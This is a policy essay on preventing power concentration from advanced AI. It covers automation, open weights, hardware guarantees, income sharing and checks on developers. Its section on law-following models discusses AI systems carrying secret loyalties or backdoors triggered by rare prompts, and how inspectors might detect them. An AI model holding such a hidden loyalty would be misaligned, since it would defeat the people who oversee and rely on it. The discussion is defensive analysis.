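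### Does competition make full automation inevitable?

Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argues that steering AI development can't work for long. Drago's *Technocalvinism* quotes its argument at length. Mechanize expects AI to help workers only while it is limited, because systems that replace them entirely will eventually be far more competitive. A country that refused to use such systems would fall behind. Societies have restrained nuclear power, but they had coal, oil and gas to use instead. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread.

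Mechanize also argues that societies discover technologies in roughly the same order. The Aztecs and the Spanish developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replies that people in ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use them for transport. His main example of successfully steering technology is renewable energy, which governments and investors supported for years before it could compete with fossil fuels on cost.

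Drago sees two ways to do the same for AI that helps people. The first is through researchers' choice of employer, which matters because few researchers can advance the field. Meta reportedly offered one of them a billion dollars and was turned down. The second is through demand from people at risk of losing their jobs, who would pay for tools that kept them competitive. Drago calls this a "countermarket".

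Drago recognises that this market has a tipping point. Workers can buy such tools only while they have wages. If enough people lost their incomes to automation first, demand would shrink, developers would leave, and the tools would fall further behind. Support would therefore achieve much more early than late.

Both writers have companies to promote; Drago's is Workshop Labs, which he co-founded. Mechanize is probably wrong that the order of inventions is fixed, and Drago's examples are enough to show it. But renewable energy succeeded by becoming as cheap as the alternative, whereas a person with an AI assistant would have to keep outperforming the AI alone, which no subsidy can ensure. Steering looks more promising as a way to gain years than as a permanent solution, but those years could still matter because people would keep their bargaining power during them.

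### Five conditions for a balance

These models and political accounts suggest five conditions. None of the accounts includes them all, and some disagree about what a condition would achieve.

1. People stay complements. Acemoglu and colleagues make this the goal, and Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, likewise wants firms in which the human and AI parts strengthen each other. Pinter's model simply assumes it. In the model of Imas and colleagues, people can remain employed and still see their wages fall, so this condition protects jobs better than it protects incomes.

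2. Rivals stay close. A customer or a government can resist a developer more easily if it has somewhere else to go. But close rivals also push each other to automate, and the corridor account warns that widely spread capabilities could weaken the state. Pinter finds that putting the agents of many firms under one controller could either increase or reduce diversion, because the controller would take account of damage to all its firms but also of the lower wages that diversion brings.

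3. People can check results. They need this to correct machines and also to know whether the other conditions still hold. Pinter's model suggests that checking has to compete with new capacity for the same money, and that no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

4. Ownership is spread. If people own part of the machines, money returns to them even when nobody hires them. This could make up for the loss of wages, which makes it the natural fallback if people stop being complements.

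5. The state is strong but constrained. Someone has to enforce property rights, break up monopolies and collect taxes, and the same institution could take everything. A state constrained only by people's labour would lose its constraint just when ownership came to depend on it.

The conditions support each other, so losing one makes the others harder to keep. People who lose their jobs get less practice at checking machines and have less money to buy shares. A leading AI developer with no close rivals can more easily influence the government. These links could push a gradual decline past a tipping point, although nobody has estimated how strong they are.

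These five conditions could also partly replace each other. A country where few people work might remain free if most people owned capital and the courts were independent. A country where few people own capital might also remain free if employers still needed workers. Requiring all five conditions would probably be too strict, since few societies have met them all.

### If AI becomes better at everything

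Economists often answer this worry with comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is worse at everything can still gain by doing what they are least bad at. Suppose an AI writes ten times as fast as a person and codes a hundred times as fast. If chips are scarce and demand for coding raises the price of an hour of AI time to $100, an hour of human writing is worth $10 because it saves six minutes of AI time. People would therefore do the writing while the AI codes.

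But if new data centres reduce the price of an AI hour to $1, an hour of human writing is worth 10 cents. Comparative advantage ensures that human work is worth something, but it may not be enough to pay for food. Imas and colleagues reach a similar result in an example where specialists keep jobs when AI first surpasses everyone, but only if the lowest wage people will accept is low enough. If AI exceeds every possible combination of human abilities, and a copy costs no more than that wage, every firm uses only machines. They don't model what happens to employment as superintelligence improves further.

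Carvalho adds that using machines could take less energy than supporting people, even for the work people are comparatively best at.

Steering AI towards complementing human work would then stop working, except where customers specifically want a human being. People would also find it very hard to check AI's work, except in areas such as formal proofs. Close rivalry might continue, but it would be between AI systems or their owners.

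Widely spread ownership and limits on state power don't require people to be better than machines at anything. A child can own a house, and a court will protect that ownership. But it is unclear why the strongest actors would keep obeying the court. They might do so out of fear of each other. If several owners had comparable AI, each might want reliable laws as protection against the rest, but they could also agree to protect only themselves.

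*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is more hopeful about institutions. It argues that people who think about the far future have underestimated the ordinary liberal toolkit, and that choosing good institutions may matter more than imagining ideal outcomes. Bullock and colleagues are less confident because they see liberal institutions as a recent equilibrium that depended on particular technologies. History partly supports both views, since liberal institutions have outlasted several technological revolutions, but people remained necessary in all of them.

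If AI became better than people at everything, a political balance could survive as long as property rights and the law still protected people who had no economic leverage. A balance of innovation probably could not survive, because machines would make most of the discoveries. People might still invent for pleasure and keep the right to decide which inventions to use.

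## Would spreading access or ownership keep power spread?

Using an AI model, for example by paying for a chatbot, is separate from owning shares in the company that built it, and a person can do either without the other. Whether a proposal would keep power spread therefore depends on what it would share, which could be the use of a model, its weights, the computing power to run it, or the income it earns.

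| What people receive | What it lets them do | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | Get work done, and check what others do with AI | The company that runs the model, or that company's government |
| A copy of the weights | Run, study and change the model without permission | Nobody, though the developer can stop publishing newer models |
| Computing power | Run many copies of a model, or train a new one | The owner of the data centre, or whoever controls its electricity and its supply of new chips |
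| Income | Buy things, including use of a model | Whoever pays it, unless a court can make them go on paying |

Customers can lose access to AI models quickly, as happened in June 2026. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign customers from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Access returned on 1 July, after almost three weeks.

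Published weights don't help much without the computing power to run them. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Later that month it published the weights so that others could host the model. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so it takes 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold one copy. Free weights therefore mainly empower organisations with data centres, and households benefit indirectly when those organisations compete to serve them.

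### Selling any model a company uses

Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. If AI capability doubled every month and a company kept each new model to itself for two months, its staff would have a model four times as capable as anything outsiders could buy. Under the rule, the police, auditors and rival companies could use the same model from the first day, and the public would know how capable it was.

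A rule that covered only access would leave the weights and the computing power with the company. If the company kept 80% of its chips for its own work and served customers with the rest, its staff would get four times as much work out of the model as all its customers combined. The rule would permit this, so to be effective it would also have to cover capacity and price.

*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on LessWrong, proposes a narrower version in which companies must let researchers at rival companies use their internal models, and argues that this would weaken the incentive to automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic builds the best coding model. Google DeepMind could use it, along with scientific data that Anthropic lacks, to develop a science model. Anthropic would have paid for the coding model without getting an exclusive advantage from it, so next time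 it might invest less in that kind of AI and wait for someone else to build it.

Coding models also earn a lot of money from ordinary customers, so companies would still want to build them. Cotra acknowledges this, and also that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first by bringing lagging companies back into the race. She sees a similar problem with deliberately keeping several companies level, because each has less time to make its AI safe in a tighter race. Her rule has some of the same problem, since rivals would be among the buyers.

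Both versions need an outside inspector, because a company might otherwise sell a weakened copy of its model or charge so much that nobody bought it. The essay says that the US government lacks the technical capacity to check how companies use models internally. Models that are too dangerous to sell pose another problem. If the company couldn't use them either, the rule would slow the leader down, which some people would welcome. If they were exempt, the company could keep exclusive use of the models that matter most for power.

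A related idea is to make developers treat all their customers alike. Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* notes that American law required railways, and later telegraph and telephone companies, to serve everyone without discrimination. *AI Neutrality* (2026) likewise treats models as a platform that other companies build products on, and offers sample wording for a law. Such a law would be harder to enforce for AI than for railways. A shipper can compare freight rates, but a developer could secretly give a disfavoured customer worse service, as Carvalho fears.

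### Sharing with chosen institutions

A developer can also give a dangerous model to a few organisations it trusts. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of the risk of cyberattacks, but its Glasswing project let organisations that maintain important software use the model to find and fix flaws. *Mythos and AI enabled coups* argues that sharing a model this way also makes a coup harder, because plotters with exclusive access to AI rely on defenders being slower than they are.

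The list would also have to include courts, legislatures, opposition parties and perhaps newspapers to protect a country against its own leaders. They could use the model to look for illegal orders or for signs that a ministry's AI served somebody else. But a court would gain little from the model without staff who understood it.

Restricting a model's release is expensive for its developer. *What Should Be Done*, an essay on American AI policy, explains that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months when it is among the best on the market. If they could sell it only to a hundred approved companies during those months, they could not justify $100 billion data centres.

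The bigger problem is who draws up the list. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* objects that with Mythos, the public had to rely on the discretion of a few executives. A government that drew up the list could leave out the institutions most likely to oppose it. Legislators could reduce this danger by giving certain kinds of institution a legal right to the same model the government uses. That right would be most useful if they established it before a government had reason to resist it.

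### Giving away the weights

Publishing a model's weights is the one form of sharing that a developer can't reverse. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that supporters see this as its strength, since no company can control who uses the model or how. Dario Amodei objects to publishing weights because the developer can't then revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse.

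OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from stricter rules on open-weight models, because they mostly sell closed ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition. The companies' commercial interest doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong. A joint British and American assessment published by NIST, the US standards agency, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5.

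Moonshot cut material about cyberattacks from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping the model's general coding skills. The company aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot also argued that open models help defenders because more organisations can inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

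*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% on Moonshot's hacking test without the cuts and 81% with them. Among other open-weight models, the earlier K3 scored 33.3% and a rival from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. They also kept its score below that of DeepSeek's model, so its release did not give hackers a better open-weight tool than they already had. But the full version would have improved on K3 by about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that. Attacking software probably takes much of the same skill as writing it. Someone with the weights, enough chips and a collection of hacking exercises could also train some of the missing ability back in.

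The Kimi case shows that a developer can make an open release somewhat less dangerous while keeping the model nearly as useful. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. But the method depends on each developer's restraint, because a single developer could undo much of the benefit by publishing an uncut model.

*Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) proposes a compromise in which each leading company would have to publish, after a delay, a small model built in the same way as its large one. Researchers could study the small model to learn about faults in the large one, because findings often carry over from small models to large ones. This would help outsiders check a company's work but hardly help them compete with it.

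### Monopoly or misuse

Wide access makes it harder for one company to dominate, but it also puts dangerous abilities in more hands. Suppose each holder of such an ability has a 1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe that nobody else can prevent. With five holders, the chance that at least one does so is about 5%. With a thousand, it is more than 99.9%.

A seizure of power works differently, because other holders can resist it. A company with the only copy of a powerful model might face no serious opposition, while one of a thousand holders would have to overcome the other 999. The case for sharing is therefore strongest for abilities that defenders can use to counter an attack. It is weakest for abilities, such as virus design, that let one attacker do irreversible harm, but the same model may have both kinds.

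People who disagree about open weights often disagree about which danger is closer. Those who expect a terrorist to misuse AI before any company can dominate will want tight control now, while those who expect a company or a president to gain unchecked power will worry more that tight control could help bring that about. Neither side can point to a past case that settles the matter.

The right to withdraw a model involves the same tradeoff. A developer that can cut off a terrorist can also cut off a newspaper, and removing that power would protect both users' access.

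Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would avoid this conflict by making attacks less effective. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he calls his approach "d/acc", where the "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration. Governments, donors and companies would speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, instead of deciding who may use AI. His examples include vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, more secure software, and systems that let ordinary users add corrections to misleading posts. Buterin thinks freedom does better where defence is easy, and gives the example of Switzerland, which its mountains helped to protect.

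Although d/acc would not need to be enforced, someone would have to pay for it. A company that installs air filters in its office also protects people its workers meet elsewhere. Because those people don't contribute to the cost, companies will tend to buy too few filters. The approach fails if attack stays easier than defence, or if one developer's AI improves so fast that everyone else's defences are obsolete before they are finished. Replacing old software and refitting buildings also takes time.

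In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin also proposed a way to stop large-scale AI chips in an emergency. The chips would run only if three international bodies signed a new permission every week. Each permission would apply to every chip, so nobody could use the system to shut off a rival's chips while keeping their own running.

### Public and national systems

A government could build or host AI as a public service, much as it runs libraries. Universities, small firms and public offices would then have a supplier that didn't need to make a profit. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model whose training data and methods are public too. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters, one-fortieth of the 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3.

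Few countries can afford to close that gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. A country that spent $1 billion on a leading model today would need between $8 billion and $43 billion to build a leading model three years from now. Copying older models is much cheaper, so a country could probably keep its own system a year or two behind the leading ones.

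Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that countries that depend on foreign AI negotiate guarantees of access, run models in data centres they control, keep open-weight models in reserve, and pool their resources with neighbours. They also recommend training specialists and fixing ordinary security failings, which still account for most successful intrusions. A hospital that had prepared in this way could switch to an older model the same day if an American company cut it off.

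A national system protects a country from foreign companies and governments but not from its own. A prime minister who controlled the public model could withhold it from critics or use it to monitor them. Universities or an independent public body could run it instead, though they would still depend on the government for money and electricity.

### Guarantees built into chips

Governments might share AI more willingly if they could verify what others did with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that handles all data going in and out. This processor could certify, for example, that a training run had stayed below an agreed limit, without revealing anything else about it. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase the secret key it uses to sign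 certificates. States could also program the processor to block forbidden work.

A developer could use such chips to give another country a model to run privately. The developer couldn't take the model back, and the country couldn't copy the weights or remove the safeguards. This would give the country lasting use without the main danger of open weights. However, Petrie and colleagues also suggest that the chips might stop working unless they received a software update every few months. Whoever approved the updates could cut the country off, unless the rules permanently protected its use.

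*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes seven agreements that could stop one state from getting too far ahead. Some would work without special chips.

| What states would agree to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Limit the size of models, their data or the computation used in training | Better algorithms would still produce better AI from the same resources |
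| Limit the total computing power in data centres | The same chips could still run better software |
| Limit how well models score on tests of ability | The tests would have to withstand deliberate cheating |
| Share access to leading models | Chips can't easily enforce this without a trusted intermediary |
| Let each bloc veto the others' AI work | A simple veto would shut down much of a rival's AI, and a selective one is hard to build |
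| Move all leading-edge development into one international project | Governments would have to give up their own projects |
| Keep armed forces near their present size | AI could still give an advantage in hacking, persuasion or strategy |

States would use the veto mainly as a bargaining tool. A country falling behind could threaten to block the leader's next big training run unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology.

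An international body would have to oversee the factories, track the chips and test samples. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If a cheat slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. If the cheat needed only one, the chance would be 0.1%. Sampling would therefore work much better against a secret data centre than against the theft of a single model, which may take only one compromised device. Other safeguards, such as sending devices to buyers at random, would have to cover that risk.

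Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a leading state would be giving up a very large advantage. It might instead promise something narrower, such as not developing weapons that could disable other countries' nuclear forces. They warn that such a promise could leave the other countries far behind by the time someone discovered an unforeseen way to threaten them. Lagging states therefore have a reason to bargain early, while they still have military and economic leverage. Even if power were perfectly balanced between states, each could still be ruled by a dictator.

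### One joint project

Some writers would put the most advanced AI into a single project and share control of it. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between companies, the United States and its allies. He thinks it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than projects run by big technology companies or by one state. Countries would join to get advanced chips, which few companies can make.

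Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites together. Nine countries would found the project, and members would ban large training runs outside it unless the project approved them. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Countries that kept to the rules would share a reserved 10% of the equity, half divided equally between countries and half by population.

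With 52% of the votes, the United States could win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The founders together would have 67% of the votes, just enough to meet the first requirement. Nothing could pass without the United States, because everyone else combined would have 48%. The founders would also share access to switches that could disable the data centres, and each would hold part of the encrypted weights.

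The project is meant to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, and to have enough of a lead that it can slow down when necessary. One of Forethought's main hesitations is that it could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes instead, with great uncertainty, that merging the Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

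The voting rules would protect the smaller members only while the United States obeyed them. Half of the computing power would be on American soil, where soldiers could keep foreign officials away from the switches. The draft treaty would also expire five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes first. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends a time limit so that a hurried first agreement doesn't become permanent. But by the time the treaty expired, the strongest member might no longer need the other members' chips or talent, and they would have to negotiate the permanent agreement from a much weaker position.

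### Sharing the income

People could also own a share of the income from AI. Carvalho's objection to a basic income is that elites who no longer needed anyone would stop paying it. The same objection applies to every scheme for sharing that income.

Under a windfall commitment, an AI company promises to give away part of any extremely large profit it makes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). The promise costs little when the company signs it, because such profits seem unlikely. Suppose a company pledged half of its profit above 1% of world output, a threshold of about $1.28 trillion in 2026. If its profit that year were $2 trillion, it would owe $360 billion, or about $44 for each person in the world.

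If competition kept profits low, the company might never owe anything. The huge but barely profitable AI companies that Goldstein and Salib imagine would fall far below the threshold. If the company did make a windfall, the recipients couldn't strike or take their business elsewhere, so they would depend on a court willing to enforce the contract against what might be the most powerful company in the world.

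Anthropic's seven founders have instead each personally pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to Fortune's report on the company's filing to go public in October 2026. This could move a great deal of money to good causes, and the founders can't easily take the shares back once they hand them over. Until then, the recipients depend on the founders' word and on their choice of causes.

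The pledge would hardly reduce the founders' control of Anthropic. Through their joint company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than electing the majority of the board, and they can keep that share while giving away the 80% they pledged. The recipients would therefore get wealth but little say in what Anthropic does.

A sovereign wealth fund like Norway's makes the state the owner. A government could buy shares in AI companies for such a fund or collect them as a tax. Alaska's fund also pays residents directly. The state constitution protects the oil money invested in the fund, but not the yearly payment. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against the people responsible, but recipients would lose that remedy if an AI-backed government stopped holding fair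 elections.

A fund also gives the government the votes attached to its shares. A president who already commanded the army could use those votes to influence the main AI companies, so a fund meant to spread wealth might concentrate power.

Citizens could hold the shares themselves. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed that large American companies give shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund, which would distribute the shares and the money from a land tax to every adult. If companies issued new shares for this and people kept them all, citizens would own about 22% of each company after ten years. That could be enough to influence a company if the shares carried votes and people voted together.

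But people who need money sell their shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply to managers and investors, who ended up controlling the companies. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people then couldn't use their shares in an emergency.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom proposes relying on ordinary investment. Companies would develop AGI within rules set by governments, and people all over the world could buy shares in them. The arrangement would include stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. It needs fewer new institutions than a joint project and could start sooner.

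Letting people buy shares in AI companies would do least for those without savings, because they would have nothing to invest. If the shares rose a hundredfold, someone who had invested $500 would have $50,000, and someone who had invested $5 million would have $500 million, still 10,000 times as much.

Small shareholders might be more secure than people who receive a basic income. A government can cut a benefit for the poor alone, but if small shareholders hold the same kind of shares as the rich, it is hard to take their shares without weakening the property rights that protect the rich too. This protection disappears if founders and large investors hold a separate class of shares, and it is weaker for foreigners, whose shares a government could seize while sparing its own citizens.

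### Bargaining over information

*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) proposes a way to give people leverage as well as income. AI companies need information that journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users produce. These people could form organisations to negotiate the terms of its use, including payment, reporting and limits on what the companies may do with it.

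They start from an old problem in economics. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero and its producer earns little. Copyright and secrecy help producers earn more, and so does the effort needed to extract anything useful from a large body of material. AI removes much of that effort. Organisations with enough capital can then profit from everyone's information, while the people who produced it have less reason to produce more.

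Two stores of information can also be worth more combined than separate, so large owners gain by merging. Vincent and colleagues see no natural limit to this. At the extreme, one or a few actors would hold nearly all the money, information and market power, which they call a "capital singularity". They doubt that open-weight models would prevent this if closed models stayed ahead, or if only people with capital could profit from the open ones.

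The weakest part of the argument is the claim that there is no limit, because mergers also bring costs and governments sometimes block them. Information also loses value with age, so a newcomer with fresh data can compete with an owner of old archives. But the argument does explain why each producer has so little power alone. Suppose losing any one of 1,000 news archives would cost a developer only $10,000, because the others cover most of the same events, but losing all of them would cost it $100 million. The publishers can get at most $10 million in total if they negotiate one by one, but they can ask for up to $100 million if they negotiate together.

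The publishers would have to stop members from selling separately, and they might break competition law by agreeing on a price. Vincent and colleagues therefore want governments to issue exemptions or clearer rules. They also want researchers to find better ways to measure how much each source improves a model, so that the organisations know how much to ask for and how to divide the money.

Unlike a dividend, this arrangement gives people something to withhold if the company stops paying. It would protect them as long as developers needed new information from people. But developers already have copies of much of what people have written, and they increasingly improve models by having them practice tasks that are scored, which requires less human writing. Until machines can attend events and report on them, journalists might keep their leverage longer than novelists, because a model can't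 learn from old text what happened at last night's town council meeting.

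## What checks on developers exist, and who checks the checkers?

A check on an AI developer works only if someone outside the company's leadership can see what the company is doing, say no to it and enforce that refusal, and the company can't remove them. Most of today's checks fail at least one of these four tests. US export controls are the clearest example of a check that has stopped a developer, but few people outside the government can review how officials use them.

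### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, developing AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". That duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over it if they own at least 2% of the stock, or $2 million worth in a listed company. Other people the company affects, such as those who lose jobs to Claude, cannot sue over it.

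Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, and that the founders decide the other three through a special share carrying 50.1% of the general vote. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Public shareholders have influence only if most founders can't agree how to vote their share, in which case its votes follow the public's, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* notes that the company's leaders had never had extra voting power, so going public strengthened their position.

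Choosing four of the seven directors should let the trust block decisions, but it may not see much of what the company does. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the filing gives trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They give advice and choose directors, so they could not stop a training run quickly. The current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the group looks suited to good governance, not AI safety.

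The trust can lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that in early October the trust had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board split three to three. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties.

It is also unclear how easily the company could remove the trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority was to grow over time. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that Anthropic has not disclosed the trust's terms, so outsiders cannot check the current rule. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees, whom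 the trust is supposed to restrain, can overrule it if they act together.

Financial commitments also limit the directors, because Anthropic would still have to pay its bills if the board voted to pause. Zinner reports that the company owes about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

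Some outsiders can now see much of what happens inside two developers. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its employees, and compared them to examiners who work full-time inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

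OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could check claims that outsiders now have to take on trust, such as the claim that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research. They might also notice a sudden acceleration in AI progress before any new model went on sale. Delays could make their reports much less useful, because a report published three months late might describe systems far weaker than the ones the company was using by then.

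METR is a weaker check than bank examiners, who work for a regulator that can fine a bank, remove its managers or close it. METR can only publish its findings, and it depends on access that the companies chose to give. An evaluator that wants access again has a reason to avoid offending the company. The arrangement therefore passes the first test and fails the other three, although a damaging report could lead a court or a legislature to act.

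### Training models to put the law first

Developers could also build a check into the models themselves by training them to put the law above their owners' orders. Suppose a minister tells an AI system to freeze the opposition party's bank accounts. A system trained this way would ask for a court order and refuse to act without one. Every copy would do the same, so the minister couldn't find a more willing one.

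LawAI, an institute that studies law and artificial intelligence, publishes work arguing that governments in particular should use AI systems trained to follow the law, with clear rules on how officials may buy, deploy and instruct them. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) supports the idea but notes that developers still have to work out how to teach a model what "following the law" means. Laws are often vague and differ between countries, and a ruler who controls the legislature can make almost anything legal. The training would therefore help most in flagrant cases, such as an order to ignore an election result.

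A developer could easily claim to have trained a model this way, so outsiders would need to verify it. A convincing inspection would have at least five parts:

1. The developer publishes the rules it trained the model to follow, including whose orders take priority.
2. Inspectors search the training data and records for anything that taught a different priority.
3. Testers give the model illegal orders in realistic simulations, including orders that seem to come from the chief executive or the president.
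4. Specialists examine the weights for a hidden loyalty.
5. Someone confirms that the copies in use are identical to the one inspected, and repeats the inspection after each update.

Testing alone would not be enough to rule out secret loyalties in a model. If a model acted on a secret loyalty only when a prompt contained a trigger found in one prompt out of a million, 10,000 random tests would have about a 1% chance of detecting it. Inspectors would therefore also need the training records and the weights, which companies guard closely. Embedded evaluators could do parts of this work, but they have no authority to insist on it.

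### What Washington has ordered and what it has asked for

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, and Anthropic had no way to remove the department as a check on it.

An executive order that month set up a "voluntary framework" under which companies give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the arrangement still works as a licensing system in practice, since OpenAI also limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Companies have good reason to treat such requests as orders after seeing a competitor lose its best products overnight.

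The public can't tell what standard the government applies. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that the administration was still withholding details of its testing framework in November. Officials could use the same power to stop a dangerous model, to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to help a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to know which they were doing.

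The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is much weaker. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI.) Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has settled what to audit. So far the commitments are only voluntary promises, but they could become a useful check if the standards are strict and the auditors publish their findings.

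### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei wants Congress to make some of these checks compulsory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed requiring frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

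The waiting period is aimed at the research feedback loop. It would give evaluators time to examine a model before that model changed the pace of research, but it would also put a leader at a disadvantage if rivals ignored it. This helps explain why, in Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, Anthropic won't slow down on its own. Amodei also opposes a general pause.

David Sacks, the presidential adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. If audits and testing cost $50 million a year, a start-up with revenue of $100 million would have to spend half of it on them. Anthropic would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue if it earned $16.8 billion every quarter, Mowshowitz's figure for the third quarter. Congress could reduce large companies' advantage by exempting small ones until they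 trained a model near the frontier.

The waiting period, by contrast, would mostly restrain the leaders, because they have the strongest models. A company trying to protect itself from competition would be unlikely to start with that rule. But capture can also happen later, if officials hope to work for the companies they regulate or depend on those companies for expertise. Strict rules for former officials, and salaries that let the government hire its own experts, would do more to prevent this than rejecting the plan.

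### Laws for frontier developers

California, New York and the European Union have already passed laws that apply to frontier developers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The state can't refuse permission for a model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

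New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. The federal government could challenge both laws. President Trump ordered officials to identify state AI laws, though Axios' *AI+ Government* reported in March 2026 that the administration had missed its deadline for announcing the list.

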